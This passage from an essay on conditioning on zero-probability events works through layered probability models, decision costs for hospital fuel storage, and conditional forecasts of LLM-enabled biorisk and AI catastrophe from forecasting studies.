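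1. If the first coin landed heads, the second must be the one on its edge, so blue has probability 2/3.
2. By the product rule, the answer is 2/3 multiplied by the probability that the first coin landed heads, given that exactly one coin landed on its edge.
3. The condition can come about through heads then edge, tails then edge, or edge then a face. All three have probability zero, and nothing we know says how likely they are relative to one another.
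4. The probability of heads in step 2 can therefore be anything from 0 to 1, and the answer anything from 0 to 2/3.

If each coin had the same small positive probability of landing on its edge, the probability of heads in step 2 would be exactly 1/4, and the answer would be 1/6. Rounding that small probability to zero loses the information that the two edges are equally likely.

One could reply that the modeller should add the missing judgement, which is easy here because the coins have the same shape. Wheeler and Cozman object that an ordinary model would calculate this number, so nobody expects to supply it. They also doubt that an automatic rule could supply it, because the models that fit the given answers differ in the number and order of their layers.

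Their other example is harder to repair. We can restate it with three warning lights in a hospital. One should be on exactly when the generator works, another exactly when the fuel pump works, and the third exactly when both work. The generator and the pump each work with probability 1/2, independently, and the engineers say the lights never fail. Then the generator and pump lights come on, but the combined light stays off. At least one light must be wrong, an event that had probability zero. The probability that the generator works can now be anything from 0 to 1. Wheeler and Cozman considered four types of independence assumption and found that none determines a single value.

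The answer depends on which light is most likely to fail. The next table shows what happens if the engineers report small error rates instead of zero.

| Error rate of generator light | Error rate of pump light | Error rate of combined light | P(generator works) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.9995 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.5 |
| 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.002 |

Demanding a single number without this information can have odd results. According to Wheeler and Cozman, one strict definition of independence rules out a probability of exactly 1/2, so someone who had no idea whether the generator worked would have to call one possibility more likely. They are right that reporting a range is more honest here, but a range from 0 to 1 is useful to a planner only as a sign that the engineers should go back and estimate their error rates.

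Ranges also arise when a planner consults several AI systems. Suppose two systems give a grid failure a probability of one in a million, and give probabilities of 0.3 and 0.4 that the hospitals would keep their power if the grid failed. A third gives the failure probability zero but answers 0.6 to the conditional question. One method discards any system that gives the condition probability zero, which leaves a range from 0.3 to 0.4. Wheeler and Cozman prefer to keep every system's conditional answer, which gives a range from 0.3 to 0.6. Their method is better here, because a system can round a tiny probability to zero and still have good information about the hospitals.

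### What a zero does to a decision

Suppose extra fuel storage would cost the hospitals $40,000 a year, and the country would lose $200 billion if they lost power in a national grid failure. In the invented report, the probability of the hospitals losing power given such a failure is 0.65, and we assume the storage would reduce it to 0.15. The next table gives the expected costs when a national failure has probability zero in layer 0.

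| Choice | Layer 0: no national failure | Layer 1: national failure |
|---|---|---|
| Buy storage | $40,000 | $30 billion, plus $40,000 |
| Don't buy | $0 | $130 billion |

A planner who follows the layers compares the choices in layer 0 first. Not buying is $40,000 cheaper there, so the planner doesn't buy, and layer 1 has no influence. The result would be the same if the losses were $200 trillion, because layer 0 multiplies them by zero. An infinitesimal probability would not change the result either, since an infinitesimal multiplied by $200 trillion is still less than a cent.

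Layer 1 would decide the matter only if the choices tied in layer 0, for example because the government paid for the storage.

Now suppose a national failure has probability 0.000001 a year. The expected cost of buying is $40,000 plus a millionth of $30 billion, or $70,000. The expected cost of not buying is a millionth of $130 billion, or $130,000. The planner should therefore buy the storage, although the only change was to raise the probability of a national failure from zero to one in a million.

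The uncertainty about the hospitals doesn't affect this choice. Across the report's range of 0.28 to 0.43, the storage reduces expected losses by about $85,000 to $115,000 a year, which is always more than it costs. A range is precise enough for a decision if every value in it favours the same choice.

### When to refuse a zero

The storage is worth buying if the probability of a national failure is above the break-even probability, which is $40,000 divided by $100 billion, or 1 in 2.5 million. If an event is possible and nobody can confidently say that its probability is below break-even, a planner should reject a reported probability of zero and ask for a small positive one. Judging whether the probability of a failure is above or below 1 in 2.5 million may be easier than naming an exact figure.

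A positive probability may still leave the decision open. The invented report puts the probability of the condition between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100,000. At the lower end, buying has an expected cost of $43,000, compared with $13,000 for not buying. At the upper end, buying has the lower expected cost, $340,000 compared with $1.3 million. The planner therefore needs better evidence about how often grids fail, and more research on the hospitals would not help much. The small probability must also come from evidence, such as the frequency of partial failures and near misses, because a made-up probability could justify almost any expense if the loss were large enough.

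A zero does no harm if the planner only wants a contingency plan. To decide which hospitals should get the first fuel deliveries after a failure, the planner needs only probabilities given the failure. The planner will use the plan only if the failure happens, so the failure's prior probability makes no difference to which plan is best.

Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, proposes giving AI forecasters access to the code, training runs and research notes of leading AI developers, and using their conditional forecasts as a trigger for regulation. The forecasters would estimate, for example, the probability of a biological disaster within 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if a system is deployed. A forecaster that rounded small probabilities to zero would never set off the trigger. If the regulator blocked a deployment, nobody would find out whether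 the forecast was accurate, as with the actions not taken in a decision market.

### If the null event happens

When an event with probability zero occurs, the conditional measure stored for it supplies the new ordinary probabilities. Halpern's rule for a list of measures is to drop every measure that gives the event probability zero, condition each of the others on the event, and keep them in the same order. If the grid fails in the seven-scenario model, layer 0 drops out and layer 1 takes its place. Layer 2 remains in reserve in case the transformers turn out to be destroyed. The unconditional probability that the hospitals keep their power is now 0.35, and a decision about emergency fuel now depends on layer 1, which had no effect on it before.

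Halpern also says the layers can be thought of as a series of hypotheses about how the world works. Someone relies on the main hypothesis until they observe an event to which it gave probability zero, then discards it and moves to the next. On this reading, observing such an event is evidence that the main hypothesis was wrong.

But the same people usually write both layers, and a mistake that led them to dismiss the failure may also have affected what they wrote about its consequences. Suppose a planner is 99% confident in a model in which the grid has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, and the hospitals keep their power with probability 0.35 if it does. The planner gives the remaining 1% to a rival model, in which the grid has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing and the hospitals then keep their power with probability 0.1. If the grid fails, Bayes' theorem raises the rival's share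 from 1% to about 91%, and the probability that the hospitals keep their power is about 0.12. If the first model had given the failure a probability of zero, the rival's share would rise to 100% and the hospitals would keep their power with probability 0.1.

The planner could have worked this out beforehand, and the report should then have said 0.12 instead of 0.35. But nobody can include a rival model they haven't thought of. After a failure, the planner should use the stored number for decisions that can't wait, and check its assumptions as soon as possible, starting with how much fuel the hospitals have.

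### A real case: AI and the risk of epidemics

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2025, reports forecasts based on a condition that had not been observed when people answered but came true soon afterwards. The study asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 generalists with excellent forecasting records, for the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then answered the same question supposing that large language models (LLMs) had reached each of 13 levels of capability.

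One condition was that AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems with laboratory experiments. The next table gives some of the experts' median answers.

| Supposition | Probability of the epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on the test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
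| The same, but with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material | 0.4% |

We can check the first two rows with the total probability rule. If AI matches the virologists with probability p, the overall 0.3% must be at least p × 1.5%, so p can be at most 20%. This fits the forecasters' other answers, since most of them didn't expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. The check is only rough, because group medians needn't satisfy the rule even if each person's answers do.

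The wording left some doubt about what the date referred to. One chart in the study's summary describes the test results as "achieved" in the first quarter of 2026, while the version in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes the tests as "performed" in that quarter. If AI had reached the required level a year earlier, tests performed in 2026 would still show it. That could matter for a forecast about 2028, because people would have had longer to misuse the technology.

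This is close to what happened. TIME reported that the survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, and that the forecasters did not know that a researcher at SecureBio, a non-profit, was testing AI systems for this ability. In April 2025, SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched the best team. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that o3 scored 43.8%, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

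The forecasters' 1.5% may not be the right replacement for 0.3%, even though the condition is now true. They expected the condition to be met at least five years later than it was, so their picture of AI progress was poor, and their conditional answers may have depended on it. Someone who imagines AI reaching this level in the 2030s may also imagine other advances that had not happened by 2025.

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, describe a later survey of 77 forecasters who answered after o3 had met the condition. The forecasters' median probability of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.3%, not 1.5%. The comparison is weak because these were different people answering a slightly broader question, which also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Still, it gives no sign of the fivefold rise that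 the first group's answers implied.

The same forecasters also predicted the results of a randomised trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. For eight weeks, 153 novices attempted tasks involved in building a virus. Some had only the internet, while others also had LLMs from mid-2025. The median forecasts were that 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the LLM group would complete all three main tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

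This result bears on the 1.5% because the trial tested a step between the condition and the epidemic. An AI system can give excellent answers about experiments without enabling a novice to carry them out. When 65 of the forecasters answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their probability of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The trial is weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026, so Parry and colleagues also asked about hypothetical trials. If a repeat with newer models found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the forecasters' median probability of an outbreak would be 0.7%.

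Events in 2028 will hardly help decide between the original numbers. If there is no epidemic, the 0.3% forecast will have given that outcome a probability of 99.7%, and the 1.5% forecast 98.5%, so the evidence will favour the lower number by a factor of only about 1.01. TIME reported that the institute planned to question the first group again, which would show whether its members revised their forecasts as they had said they would, but not whether they were right to.

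A government should also be careful with the fall from 1.25% to 0.4%. As with mask requirements and COVID-19 deaths, the difference may not measure cause and effect, because a country might adopt compulsory screening after a recent scare. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, suggests that AI systems could separate cause from coincidence by forecasting many combinations of circumstances, which would be too tedious for people. But Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier. Researchers in the field thought AI systems were still behind the best human forecasters on conditional questions, although the systems now equal or beat those forecasters on ordinary ones.

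AI systems already publish conditional forecasts of catastrophes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a public dashboard with forecasts from four leading models. In September 2026, their median probability that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least 10% of humanity was 0.47% by the end of 2030 and 6% by the end of 2050, with answers for 2050 ranging from 1.5% to 7.5%. These reports define the event and the period, and each model submits a short explanation and its main sources, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026).

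The conditional forecasts on the dashboard are harder to interpret. Each model predicted the best score that any AI system would have on a capabilities index six months later, and the median prediction was 176. The probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 was 1.42 times as high when each model assumed that the score would be at its own 75th percentile. But one model's 75th percentile might be 178 and another's 185, so the models may have assumed different scores. A planner could compare their answers if all four assumed the same result, such as a score of at least 180.
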